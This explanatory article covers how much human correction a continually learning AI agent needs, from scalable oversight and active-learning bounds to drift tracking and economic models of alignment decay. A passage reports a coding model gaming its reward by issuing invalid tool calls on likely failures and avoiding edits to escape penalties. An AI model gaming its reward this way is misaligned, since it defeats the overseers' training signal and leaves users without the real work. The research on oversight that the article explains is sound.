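# How much correction a learning agent needs, and what sets the threshold

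## What is being asked, and in what units is correction counted?

A machine-learning system that keeps learning after its release can drift from the behaviour people want. Somebody then has to correct it by checking part of what it does and supplying the right answer, and every check takes time and attention. Statisticians, control engineers, roboticists and AI safety researchers have all studied how little checking is enough and what that minimum depends on, though under different names and often in different units.

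Consider an AI office assistant that answers mail, books meetings and approves small refunds. It makes about 10,000 decisions a day and updates itself every night from the day's experience. The one employee responsible for it has time to check 100 decisions a day.

The assistant is the *agent* and the employee is its *overseer*, though an overseer can also be a group of people or another AI system. The *target* is the behaviour the overseer wants. It may stay fixed or change, as when the company lowers its refund limit. A *correction* is a signal from the overseer that lets the agent learn what the right behaviour was, or which of two behaviours was better. A check that confirms a decision also counts, so the employee supplies 100 corrections a day even when she finds nothing wrong. A *query* is a question the agent asks her about a case it has picked.

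*Drift* is movement of the agent away from the target, or of the target away from the agent, between corrections. *Error* is the gap between them at a given moment. For the assistant, error is the share of its decisions the employee would have wanted made differently. For a self-driving car, it might be the distance from the middle of the lane. A small error is hard to detect with 100 checks a day. At an error of 2%, the assistant makes 200 wrong decisions a day, and the employee's random checks find two on average. At 0.5%, it still makes 50, and on about three days in five the employee finds none.

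The case is invented, but similar systems are in use. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. It also describes two cases of drift, both caused by the training itself. The engineers had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool (to read a file, say) with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. When left unchecked, this habit sharply reduced the rate of edits. The team noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward. Both fixes changed the scoring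 rule, so a single correction affected every later decision of that kind.

The same update can cause a lot of drift in one model and almost none in another. In *Safe Personal RSI*, the Kicker Research Team (2026) tested a personal assistant whose underlying model stays fixed while its written instructions change. With the model Qwen3-14B and the original instructions, 140 runs on manipulative e-mails produced 21 violations, such as disclosing private information. Two edits to the instructions raised that to 39 and 55. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same edits caused at most one violation. The team designed the edits to be risky, so these figures don't show how much drift a typical nightly update causes.

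### Scalable oversight

The question entered AI safety in 2016 as "scalable oversight", one of five practical research problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The problem arises when a goal is "too expensive" to evaluate often. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The robot could settle doubtful cases by asking the staff whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask all day long. In training it has to rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as visible dirt on the floor, which follow the real goal only roughly.

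Amodei and colleagues framed the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps but is judged on its performance across all of them. It may choose which rewards to see or get them at random. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every reward were visible. They proposed research on how to use a limited budget of visible rewards well, but did not derive how small the budget could get before the method fails.

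The term has since widened. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses it for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, so the overseer may lack ability as well as time. Limited time is still a problem. *Concrete Problems* had suggested using proxies for the true goal that are easier to evaluate, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes their current form, an AI judge that costs less than human review and checks what people don't have time to. Such a judge could read all 10,000 of the assistant's decisions, but it would be less accurate than the employee. Simply adding its 10,000 weak corrections to the employee's 100 strong ones would therefore make little sense as a measure of a day's oversight.

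### Total, rate and share

Even without an AI judge there are three ways to count the employee's work. After a month she has supplied 3,000 corrections in total. Her rate is 0.01 corrections per decision. And if the assistant trains each night on the whole of the day's record, her checks make up 1% of its training data. These figures sound interchangeable and they come apart as soon as anything in the set-up changes:

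| Situation | Total so far | Rate per decision | Share of that night's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30, as described | 3,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Day 30, but with 20,000 decisions a day | 3,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Day 30, but training on only 1,000 records a night, all 100 checked ones among them | 3,000 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Day 60, the employee having stopped on day 30 | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |

The total number of corrections is the right quantity when the target is fixed and the agent doesn't drift from it after learning it, because there is then a finite amount to teach. Learning theorists call the number of corrections needed to bring error below a stated level the *label complexity*. Once the employee has supplied that many, she can stop. In that situation, the last row of the table is harmless.

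If the agent or the target keeps moving, the last row is a serious problem, and the useful quantity is a rate. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study an agent that builds a document or a website in T stages while a person reviews it at K of them. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of supervised self-improving agents, also uses frequency as its measure. A rate needs a stated step, such as a decision or an update. If the assistant updated itself every five hours, as Composer can, 100 checks a day would still be 0.01 per decision, but the number per update would fall from 100 to about 21.

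The share matters because the agent also learns from the unchecked records. An assistant that trains on 9,900 of its own unchecked decisions trains on its mistakes as if they were correct. The share is the natural unit for a self-training loop, in which a model trains repeatedly on data, tasks or scores that it produced itself. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement by the absence of continuous human supervision. But the share is a poor measure of effort, because the company can raise it from 1% to 10% by discarding unchecked records, as in the third row, without the employee telling the assistant anything new.

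A finding that "1% is enough" means little unless the reader knows what the 1% is a percentage of. A proof that 3,000 examples are enough to learn a fixed target does not show that 100 examples a day are enough to track a changing one.

### Bits, rules and reward models

Corrections also differ in how much they convey, and the *bit* puts them on one scale. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer has probability p, the information is on average

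H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is less than one bit whenever p differs from one half. So 100 yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 100 bits a day. If the assistant is already right 99% of the time and the employee checks at random, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits, and her day's work comes to eight. A random check becomes less informative as the agent improves. A rewritten reply, on the other hand, can carry far more than one bit.

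In learning theory, the agent starts with a set of possible rules, and corrections narrow it down. The number of corrections it needs depends on how rich the set is. The usual measure of richness for yes-or-no rules is the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A set of rules *shatters* a group of cases if, for every way of answering yes or no to those cases, some rule in the set gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest group that the set shatters. For example, the set of rules "approve any refund below x", with one rule for each x, shatters a single refund because some rule approves it and another refuses it. The set can't shatter two refunds of different sizes, because no rule approves the larger and refuses the smaller, so d = 1. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have d = 2.

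Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, settled how d translates into a total. To reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of cases, a learner needs a number of randomly drawn examples proportional to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

provided that the target is one of the rules in the set. If d is infinite, no finite number will do. An older lower bound that Hanneke cites, (d − 1)/(32ε), comes with an explicit constant. Suppose the assistant's rules have d = 1,000 and the employee wants an error of 1% with 99% confidence. In the worst case she needs at least 3,122 examples, a little over a month of checks. The assumption that the target lies in the set is doing real work here. Without it, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, recount, the classical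 guarantee scales as d/ε², which at 1% error is larger by a factor of a hundred. They prove that much of the gap closes for some sets of rules if the right answer to each case is always the same.

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that, for a hard enough distribution of cases, the examples must together carry at least (1 − δ)(1 − H(1/4))d − H(δ) bits about the target, where d is the VC dimension. With the numbers above, that is about 187 bits. This is small compared with 3,122 examples because the proof places only 4ε of the probability on the cases that distinguish one rule from another. At ε = 1%, 96 random examples in 100 give the learner no information about the target.

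Most language models receive human correction in another form, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as reinforcement learning that takes its goal from human feedback instead of from a reward function written by an engineer. In the common version, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A *reward model* is trained to predict their choices and can score any output. The agent is then trained to raise that score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) based a research direction on learning the reward first and then training on it. Because the reward model can score outputs that no person has seen, the number of training steps can grow without more human judgements. Each comparison still carries at most one bit of information. The agent is also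 now trained on the reward model's score, which may differ from the human judgement it is meant to predict.

### Hard thresholds and tolerance thresholds

"Enough" correction can mean two things. A *hard threshold* is a rate of correction below which error grows without limit. A *tolerance threshold* is the rate at which the lasting error equals the level the overseer is willing to accept. The tolerance threshold depends on somebody's choice: an employee who can live with 200 wrong decisions a day needs fewer checks than one who will accept 20. A hard threshold does not move with anyone's patience. (An error counted as a share of decisions cannot pass 100%, so there the practical sign of a hard threshold is an error that keeps climbing towards its ceiling in spite of the corrections.)

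Whether a hard threshold exists at all depends on how errors behave between corrections. Two of the cases that Luo and Ding work out have none above zero. They assume that each review settles completely what the person wants at that moment, after which the target shifts at random, with variance σ² per stage. In the first case the shifts simply pile up, as in a random walk, and r stages after a review the expected squared error is σ²r. With no reviews it grows for ever, but any fixed interval between reviews keeps it bounded. In the second case the target tends to return to an average, each deviation shrinking by a factor α per stage, and the expected squared error is

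σ²(1 − α²ʳ) / (1 − α²).

For α = 0.9, the squared error levels off at about 5.3σ² even without reviews. If the overseer accepts a squared error of 10σ², the tolerance threshold is one review every ten stages in the first case and zero in the second.

A hard threshold appears when errors cause more errors and each correction removes only part of them. Suppose the assistant's error grows by 5% a day because it trains on its own mistakes, and each round of correction halves the error. With a round every 14 days, the error is multiplied by 1.05¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 0.99 per round and slowly shrinks toward zero. With a round every 15 days, the factor is 1.04 and the error keeps growing. If each round removed the error entirely, there would be no such threshold.

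An economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has no cliff either, though its tolerance threshold can be very demanding. Write τ for the degree of alignment, between 0 and 1, T for the effort spent on verification and D for the pressure towards drift. The model's equation rearranges to

dτ/dt = T(1 − τ) − Dτ.

With constant effort T, alignment τ settles at T/(T + D). With no effort, it decays exponentially towards zero. Halving the effort lowers the level at which alignment settles but does not cause a runaway decline. Holding τ at 0.9 takes an effort of 9D, and holding it at 0.99 takes 99D. The required effort rises this steeply because the model assumes that correction acts only on the misaligned part, 1 − τ, which shrinks as alignment improves. Nobody has measured whether this assumption holds.

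Designers tend to decide first how much drift or error is acceptable. *SAHOO* (2026), a scheme for self-improving systems, requires an index of goal drift to stay under a learned limit through every cycle of improvement. The limit sets how much drift is acceptable, but not how much correction is needed to stay under it, and for some limits no amount of correction may be enough. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats human feedback as a channel of limited capacity, usually constrained by the cognitive capacity of the person giving it, and derives a lower bound on error that does not depend on the size of the data set. An overseer who requires an error below that bound cannot achieve it by collecting more feedback through the same channel.

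## How many corrections does it take to learn a target that stays put?

If the target is fixed and the agent keeps what it learns, the overseer can eventually stop making corrections. How soon depends mostly on who chooses the cases to check and how reliable the answers are.

Suppose the office assistant has to learn the company's refund limit. The limit is one of 1,000 amounts up to $100, spaced ten cents apart, so the assistant starts with 1,000 candidate rules. On each request, it makes the decision that most of the remaining rules give. When the employee tells it that a decision was wrong, it discards every rule that gave that decision, which is at least half of them. The right rule always survives. Since 1,000 halved nine times is less than two, the assistant can make at most nine mistakes, whatever order the requests arrive in. With N rules, the bound is log₂ N. Learning theorists call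 this method the *halving algorithm*, and *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) applies it to this kind of rule, a cut-off on a grid of points.

The bound of nine counts mistakes, not checks, and it assumes that the assistant hears the right answer after every decision. If the employee checks each refund with a probability of 1%, the assistant may make as many as 900 mistakes on average before she has caught nine.

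Because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, it is only 19 mistakes for a million rules. For a large neural network, the bound is too large to be useful. A billion parameters of 16 bits each can take up to 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, which gives a bound of 16 billion mistakes.

Nick Littlestone found the exact bound in the 1980s. It is defined using trees with a case at every fork, where each of the two possible answers leads to another case. A set of rules shatters such a tree if, for every path of answers from top to bottom, some rule in the set gives exactly those answers. The *Littlestone dimension* is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the set shatters. An adversary can follow this tree down and declare the agent wrong at every fork, forcing one mistake per level. Littlestone proved that the best learner never makes more mistakes than that, as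 *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts.

*Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) shows that the Littlestone dimension of any finite set of rules lies between the VC dimension and log₂ N. For infinite sets, it can be far above the VC dimension. For example, if the refund limit can be any amount at all, the VC dimension is still 1, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can always name an amount between the largest approved refund and the smallest refused one. Ordinary customers don't pick their refunds to trip up the assistant, and the VC dimension is the better guide when cases arrive at random.

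### Choosing the questions

Suppose the limit can now be any amount between $0 and $100, and the employee wants the assistant to estimate it to within ten cents, or 0.001 of the range. Requests are spread evenly over the range.

If she checks requests at random (*passive learning*), the assistant learns nothing new from most of her answers, because they concern amounts far from the limit. After n checks, the nearest checked request on each side of the limit is about $100/n away on average. For 99% confidence, the assistant needs about 2,300 checks if it guesses the middle of the gap, and about 5,300 if it picks any limit that fits the answers. At 100 checks a day, that takes between three and eight weeks.

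If the assistant chooses the questions (*active learning*), it can ask about $50, then about $25 or $75, and so on, halving the gap each time. After ten answers the gap is under ten cents. Nine answers are enough if it then guesses the middle of the gap. Eight can't be enough for every limit, because eight yes-or-no answers distinguish only 256 outcomes and it takes 500 stretches of 20 cents to cover the range. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, give the general pattern for cut-offs, which is that the number of labels needed to reach error ε is proportional to 1/ε for passive learning and log(1/ε) for active learning. Getting within one cent takes ten times as many random checks, or 23,000, while binary search needs four more questions.

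In binary search, the assistant needs the employee's answer to one question before it can choose the next. If she replies only once a day, ten questions take ten days. The assistant could instead ask 31 evenly spaced questions on the first day and 31 more, inside the remaining gap, on the second. It would then need 62 answers instead of ten, but would find the target in two days.

### The hidden interval

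A small change to the rule removes most of this advantage. Suppose scammers always ask for refunds within one particular ten-cent range, out of 1,000 possible ranges, and the assistant must learn to refuse them. If it asks about any other range, the answer is "fine", which rules out only that range. The assistant needs about 500 questions on average and 999 in the worst case. Random checks would take 1,000 on average to hit the right range, so choosing the questions only halves the average number needed.

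Sanjoy Dasgupta pointed out in 2005 that even simple problems can behave this way, according to Steve Hanneke's *Activized Learning* (2011). *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), by Hanneke and Liu Yang, identifies which problems do, using the *star number*. This is the size of the largest group of cases for which, starting from one rule in the set, switching to another rule can change the answer on any single case and leave the others unchanged. For refund limits it is two, because a slightly lower limit changes the answer just below the original limit and a slightly higher one changes the answer just above it. For ranges it is infinite. As Wang and Dughmi restate the result, an infinite set of rules with a finite star number needs on the order of log(1/ε) queries, whatever the distribution of cases. If the star number is infinite, the worst distribution takes at least on the order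 of 1/ε queries.

This result assumes that the agent picks its questions from real cases. Suppose the refund rule depends on the amount and the age of the customer's account, and a straight line separates approvals from refusals. If the real cases lie on a convex curve, each one can be separated from all the others by some line, and the problem is as hard as the hidden interval. An agent that may invent cases again needs only about log(1/ε) questions, because it can ask about points off the curve and search for the line directly. Invented cases don't help with the hidden interval. They can also be unnatural or hard to interpret, so researchers have often regarded them as impractical.

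The learner can also ask broader questions. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) studies queries about a whole region, such as "are all refunds between $0 and $50 fine?" Ten of these find the scammers' range. But each is harder to answer because the employee has to think about 500 ranges at once, so the number of questions understates her work.

The interval example also shows that an assistant can be right before it knows that it is. If there are no scammers, an assistant that starts by assuming so is right from the beginning and needs no corrections, but it has to ask about all 1,000 ranges to be certain. Hanneke proves in *Activized Learning* that, when the answers are free of errors, any passive method for a set of rules with finite VC dimension has an active counterpart that eventually needs fewer corrections to become accurate, for every nontrivial target and distribution.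 The theorem doesn't tell an overseer when she can stop, because that depends on the larger number of corrections, which includes the checking.

### Asking only where the rules disagree

Binary search is made for cut-offs. In 1994 David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner proposed a method that works for any set of rules, provided that one of them is always right:

1. Keep every rule that fits all the answers so far.
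2. Take the next case. If all the remaining rules give the same answer, accept it without asking.
3. If they disagree, ask the overseer and discard the rules that gave the wrong answer.
4. Stop when the remaining rules disagree on less than a share ε of cases.

Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, describes this as the least to expect from an active learner, since it skips only questions whose answers it can work out for itself. It doesn't look for informative ones. For the refund limit, it asks about random amounts inside the gap instead of the middle one, so it needs about 15 questions on average instead of ten. It also uses many unchecked cases, because towards the end only about one request in 1,000 falls inside the gap, but an assistant that makes 10,000 decisions a day has plenty of them.

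How well the method does on other rules depends on how quickly disagreement shrinks as the rules improve. Take all the rules whose answers differ from the target's on at most a share r of cases, and let D(r) be the share of cases on which at least two of those rules disagree. The *disagreement coefficient* is the largest value of the ratio between them:

θ = sup D(r) / r, over all r > 0.

For refund limits, the rules within r of the target disagree on a stretch of length r on each side, so θ = 2. For a range of width w, Hanneke calculates that θ is the larger of 1/w and 4. The 1/w arises because once r exceeds w, a short enough range anywhere on the line counts as close to the target, so the rules disagree everywhere. The scammers' range has w = 0.001, so θ = 1,000. For linear rules through the origin in k dimensions, with cases spread uniformly over a sphere, θ lies between about 0.8√k and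 3.1√k, which is between about 25 and 99 in 1,000 dimensions.

The coefficient enters the bound through a halving argument, applied to the region of disagreement instead of the number of rules. After roughly θd queries inside the region, where d is the VC dimension, the surviving rules are wrong on at most 1/(2θ) of it. By the definition of θ, rules that close to the target can disagree on at most half the old region. So every θd queries or so halve the region, and reaching error ε takes about θd log(1/ε) of them. Hanneke's exact statement is that after n queries, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

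2 exp( −n / [12θ(d ln(22θ) + ln(3n/δ))] ).

This formula is too loose for planning how many queries to make. For the refund limit, with 99% confidence and an error of 0.001, it gives about 3,200 queries, but the method really needs about 15. Even random checks would take only about 2,300. The formula does correctly show how slowly the number of queries grows as the allowed error shrinks. For an error of one in a million, the guarantee only doubles to about 6,400 queries, while the number of random checks rises a thousandfold to 2.3 million.

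Calculating θ for the rules people use is hard. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives the first analysis of θ for decision trees, which classify a case by a series of simple tests. Under certain assumptions, the number of queries grows only as a power of a logarithm. Without those assumptions, θ has no useful bound and active learning loses its advantage.

### What wrong answers cost

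So far the employee has always been right. Suppose instead that each answer is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. Discarding a rule after one contradiction is now dangerous, because it may be the right rule. The simplest remedy is to ask each question m times and follow the majority. Right answers lead wrong ones by m(1 − 2h) on average, while chance moves the result by about √m. For the lead to exceed the chance variation, m must be at least on the order of

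1/(1 − 2h)².

This factor is small for a careful overseer and very large for one who is close to guessing. The table shows its effect when the assistant must locate the refund limit to within ten cents with 99% confidence. The last column follows because an answer with error rate h carries at most 1 − H(h) bits, and the assistant needs about nine bits.

| Share of wrong answers | 1/(1 − 2h)² | Binary search, repeating each question | Approximate minimum for any method |
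|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 90 | 17 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 210 | 32 |
| 40% | 25 | about 2,300 | about 300 |

Repetition works only if the mistakes are independent. An employee who has misread the policy will give the same wrong answer every time.

People are also more often wrong about some cases than others. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, distinguish two more realistic models. Under *Massart noise*, the error rate varies from case to case but always stays a fixed distance below one half. Under *Tsybakov noise*, some cases may be close to a coin toss as long as they are rare. A parameter α between 0 and 1 measures how rare. They prove that for randomly chosen cases the number of labels grows as

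(d + log(1/δ)) / ε^(2−α),

which settles a question that had been open for twenty years. If coin-toss cases are very rare, α is near 1 and the cost is close to the 1/ε of error-free learning. If they are common, it approaches 1/ε². At ε = 1% and α = ½, the denominator makes it ten times the error-free cost.

Tsybakov noise is a particular problem for active learning because the refunds the employee is least sure about are probably those near the limit, which are the ones binary search queries. Hanneke shows in *Rates of Convergence* that active learning still beats the known passive rates under such noise if θ is finite, but the reduction in corrections may no longer be exponential. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, restores the exponential reduction, without assuming that near coin tosses are rare, by letting the agent decline to decide uncertain cases at a controlled penalty.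 The agent then doesn't have to learn which answer is slightly more likely in those cases. In an office, somebody still has to decide them, so part of the work saved in training has to be done later.

### When no rule fits

The target may also lie outside the agent's set of rules. Let ν be the error of the best rule in the set and ε the *excess error*, the amount by which the agent may do worse than that rule.

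Suppose that one refund request in ten concerns damaged goods without a photograph, and the employee decides these almost at random, approving either 55% or 45% of them. The assistant can only approve them all or refuse them all. Either choice makes it wrong on about 5% of all requests, but the worse choice has an error rate one percentage point higher than the better one. The assistant needs about 540 of the employee's answers on such requests to find the better choice with 99% confidence. If she approved either 52.5% or 47.5% instead, the difference in error rate would be half as large, but finding the better choice would take four times as many answers. Choosing which of these requests to ask about doesn't reduce the number needed, because they all look alike to the assistant. But asking only about these requests avoids the nine in ten random checks that would have gone to other requests.

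The general bounds have the same shape. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, set the standard ones side by side. Leaving out logarithmic factors, passive learning needs about d(ν + ε)/ε² labels and active learning about

dθ(ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε²).

With ν = 5% and ε = 1%, that comes to 600d for passive learning and about 30θd for active learning. The bound for active learning is much lower when θ is small. When θ = 1,000, it is fifty times higher than the bound for passive learning, so it gives no reason to choose the questions.

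The term (ν/ε)² is unavoidable. Hanneke's *Rates of Convergence* reports that, for most sets of rules, every active learner meets some distribution on which its excess error after n queries is no better than about ν/√n, and solving for n gives (ν/ε)². Whether the factor θ in front of it was also unavoidable stayed open for about two decades, until Hanneke's 2025 paper *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* proved that it is not. For every set of rules, the leading term of the best possible label complexity is smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to ν. With ν = 5%, that is roughly a twentyfold saving when ε is small. The theorem also covers the hidden interval. When ν is zero, the leading term vanishes, and the 1/ε labels the interval requires come from the smaller terms that remain.

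Even when a few well-chosen queries would be enough to learn the target, an agent may not be able to find them. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) presents an algorithm that needs at most on the order of log N times as many queries as the best possible algorithm. Improving on that factor is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it in a reasonable time on every large problem.

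### A teacher who knows the answer

The employee knows the refund policy, so she can offer examples without waiting for the assistant to ask. Two examples determine the limit: the largest refund she would approve, and one ten cents larger that she would refuse. The scammers' range takes only one example, a refund inside it that she would refuse, because that rules out the other 999 ranges. If the assistant had to choose what to ask, it might have needed 999 questions to find the range.

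The *teaching dimension* of a rule, which Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns developed in the 1990s, is the smallest number of examples that eliminate every other rule in the set. The teaching dimension of the whole set is the number needed for the rule that is hardest to teach. An agent that chooses its own questions can't become certain of the target with fewer corrections than the best teacher needs, because a teacher could have used the same cases as examples. Wang and Dughmi show that the natural extension of the teaching dimension to invented cases doesn't fully determine which sets of rules an agent can learn quickly. They offer a replacement based on halving, but only as a conjecture.

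A good teacher has to know which rules the agent is considering. If the assistant allows for a second range of scam refunds, her single example is no longer enough. Some targets take many examples even with a good teacher. To teach the assistant that there are no scammers, she has to show it a legitimate refund in each of the 1,000 ranges, because scammers could still be using any range she leaves out.

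## What rate of correction holds an agent to a target that moves?

When a company changes its refund policy, some of the employee's old answers become wrong, and the assistant can't tell which. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, compared this problem to the story of Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke up out of step with the world. They imagined him waking for one day each week, month or year, and asked, "How long can one nap before losing touch with the world?"

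### How far back to look

The best number of recent corrections for an assistant to learn from lies between the last few, which provide too little information, and all of them, many of which are out of date. A rough calculation can estimate this number.

Let D be the share of cases on which the right answer changes from one decision to the next, q the share of decisions the employee checks, and d the VC dimension of the assistant's rules. The last m decisions contain qm corrections. If the target had stood still, learning from them would leave an error of about d/(qm). But the target has moved by up to mD since the oldest of them. Adding the two gives

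error ≈ d/(qm) + mD.

The first term shrinks as the window grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at m = √(d/(qD)), and there

error ≈ 2√(dD/q).

For d = 10 and D = 0.00001, this gives:

| Share of decisions checked | Best window (decisions) | Corrections in the window | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 10% | about 3,200 | about 320 | 6.3% |
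| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 20% |

Checking a tenth as often raises the error only about threefold, because the assistant can partly make up for it by looking further back.

Solving for q gives the tolerance threshold for an acceptable error ε:

q ≈ 4dD/ε².

The number of checks needed doubles when the drift doubles, and quadruples when the allowed error is halved. Suppose the refund policy shifts so that the right answer changes for 0.1% of requests each day. At 10,000 decisions a day, D is 0.0000001. With d = 10, the employee's 100 daily checks hold the error at 2%, and the best window is ten days. Holding the error at 1% would take 400 checks a day. The lowest error she could reach is 0.2%, which would require checking all 10,000 decisions.

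If the policy changes with time, the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the number of decisions. If business doubles to 20,000 decisions a day, 100 checks a day still hold the error at 2%, even though the number of checks per decision has halved. If the drift comes from the assistant's own updates and each decision adds to it, the number of checks has to double too.

There is no hard threshold here. With fewer checks the error settles at a higher level, but it does not run away.

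The calculation is a heuristic. It leaves out constants and logarithms, treats every correction in the window as if it were as stale as the oldest, and assumes that the two sources of error add.

### What any method can achieve

The proved results have almost the same form. Helmbold and Long's method keeps a window of recent corrections, with a length proportional to (d/ε) log(1/ε), and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. It can't discard a rule after a single contradiction, because today's right rule may contradict last week's right answer. They prove that this holds the error at ε, whatever the distribution of cases, as long as the drift from one correction to the next is at most a constant times

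ε² / (d ln(1/ε)).

Philip Long later removed the logarithm, as Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) recount in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*. His result implies an error of at most a constant times √(dD) when the overseer checks every decision. If she checks one decision in ten, the target moves up to ten times as far between corrections, so D/q replaces D. Helmbold and Long note that their bounds can be used in this way to decide how often to sample. Their example is an assembly line whose machines slowly slip out of alignment, where inspecting an item may be expensive or even destroy it.

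They also prove that no method can do much better, however much computing power it has. Their example is a water truck driving down a dusty road. The truck is either spraying or empty, with equal probability, and every minute somebody picks a random point on the road and asks the learner whether it is wet. Any point ahead of the truck is dry. The first time the point is behind the truck, the learner has to guess, but the answer reveals whether the truck is spraying. With n trucks on n roads, the learner has to find this out for each truck separately. If the trucks together pass a share D of the total road length each minute, it takes on the order of √(n/D) minutes before somebody is likely to have picked a point behind any given truck. By then the trucks have passed a share of about √(nD) of the total length, and the learner is still guessing about much of the road behind them.

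For linear rules in n dimensions, no method can guarantee an error of ε once D reaches e⁴ε²/n. With a VC dimension of 10 and D = 0.00001, every method therefore has a worst-case error of at least 0.13%. The heuristic gave 2%, about fifteen times as much. The theory establishes how the error grows with drift and with the richness of the rules, but it is a poor guide to the actual number of checks.

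Hanneke, Kanade and Yang give a method that sets the window from the corrections, so the agent doesn't need to know how fast the target is moving. The window extends back as far as some rule still fits the corrections with only about d mistakes, up to a logarithmic factor. When the target moves faster, old and new corrections conflict sooner and the window shortens. The guarantee covers any pattern of drift, including long periods with little or no movement. If the total drift grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the share of mistakes falls towards zero. For linear rules in the plane, they show that this condition is also necessary. An overseer whose target keeps moving at a steady pace will therefore always face some steady share of mistakes.

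### Choosing questions about a moving target

Active learning has a new problem when the target moves. An agent that asks only about cases on which its remaining rules disagree never checks the cases on which they agree, so it doesn't detect changes in the target there.

Hanneke and colleagues solve this by having the agent start over after every batch of about √(d/D) decisions, restoring every rule it had discarded. Within each batch, the agent asks only about cases on which the remaining rules disagree. Because the target also moves a little during the batch, the agent drops a rule only when that rule makes clearly more mistakes than the best one.

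For linear rules through the origin, with cases spread uniformly over a sphere, the share of mistakes and the share of decisions the agent asks about are both proportional to √(dD), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and D = 0.00001, √(dD) is 1%, so the agent would ask about one decision in a hundred and be about as accurate as one that hears the answer every time. But the bound on queries also contains the factor log^(3/2)(1/(dD)), which is 28 here, so even with a constant of one it allows questions about 28% of decisions. The saving becomes large when drift is slow, and at D = 0.000000001 the same bound is 0.8%.

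For other sets of rules, the bound on the number of queries also includes a factor of θ, the disagreement coefficient. Because the target may move to any rule in the set, the bound uses the largest θ among them. For the scammers' hidden ten-cent range, θ is about 1,000, so the bound doesn't rule out a query about every decision.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for the office. To hold the error at 2%, the assistant could allow 1% for imperfect learning and 1% for drift. At 0.1% of drift a day, it would have to relearn the policy every ten days. Each round of relearning takes about θd ln(1/0.01) questions, or 46θ. For θ = 2, that is about nine questions a day, compared with 100 random checks.

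### Steady effort against steady drift

All of these results describe an agent that tracks a moving target. The economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also covers an agent that drifts away from a fixed target. In that model, alignment settles at effort / (effort + drift pressure).

The drift pressure is a sensitivity multiplied by what the paper calls the measurability gap. The gap is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify. If the gap is zero or negative, there is no drift pressure. If the gap doubles, an overseer who was holding alignment at 90% has to double her effort to prevent it from falling to 82%. The paper predicts that the gap will widen as computing power grows, because automating tasks gets cheaper while verification still depends on people's time and experience. A fixed amount of oversight would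 therefore maintain less alignment every year.

The model has no hard threshold because it assumes that correction acts on the misaligned part of the system and drift on the aligned part. As alignment falls, correction has more to work on and drift has less, so the two always balance somewhere. The paper also gives an earlier version of the equation without this assumption, in which safety work and human-made training data raise alignment, and drift lowers it, at rates that don't depend on how aligned the system already is. That version has a hard threshold. Alignment falls to zero if the additions are smaller than the drift, and rises to its maximum if they are larger. The paper presents no measurements that would favour either version, and neither covers the case where drift speeds up as alignment falls.

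The paper also considers using AI to verify AI. It multiplies the drift pressure by a penalty "much greater than one", because a checker with the same architecture as the agent is likely to have the same blind spots. The paper gives no figure for the penalty, but if it were ten, the effort that holds alignment at 90% without the penalty would hold it at 47%.

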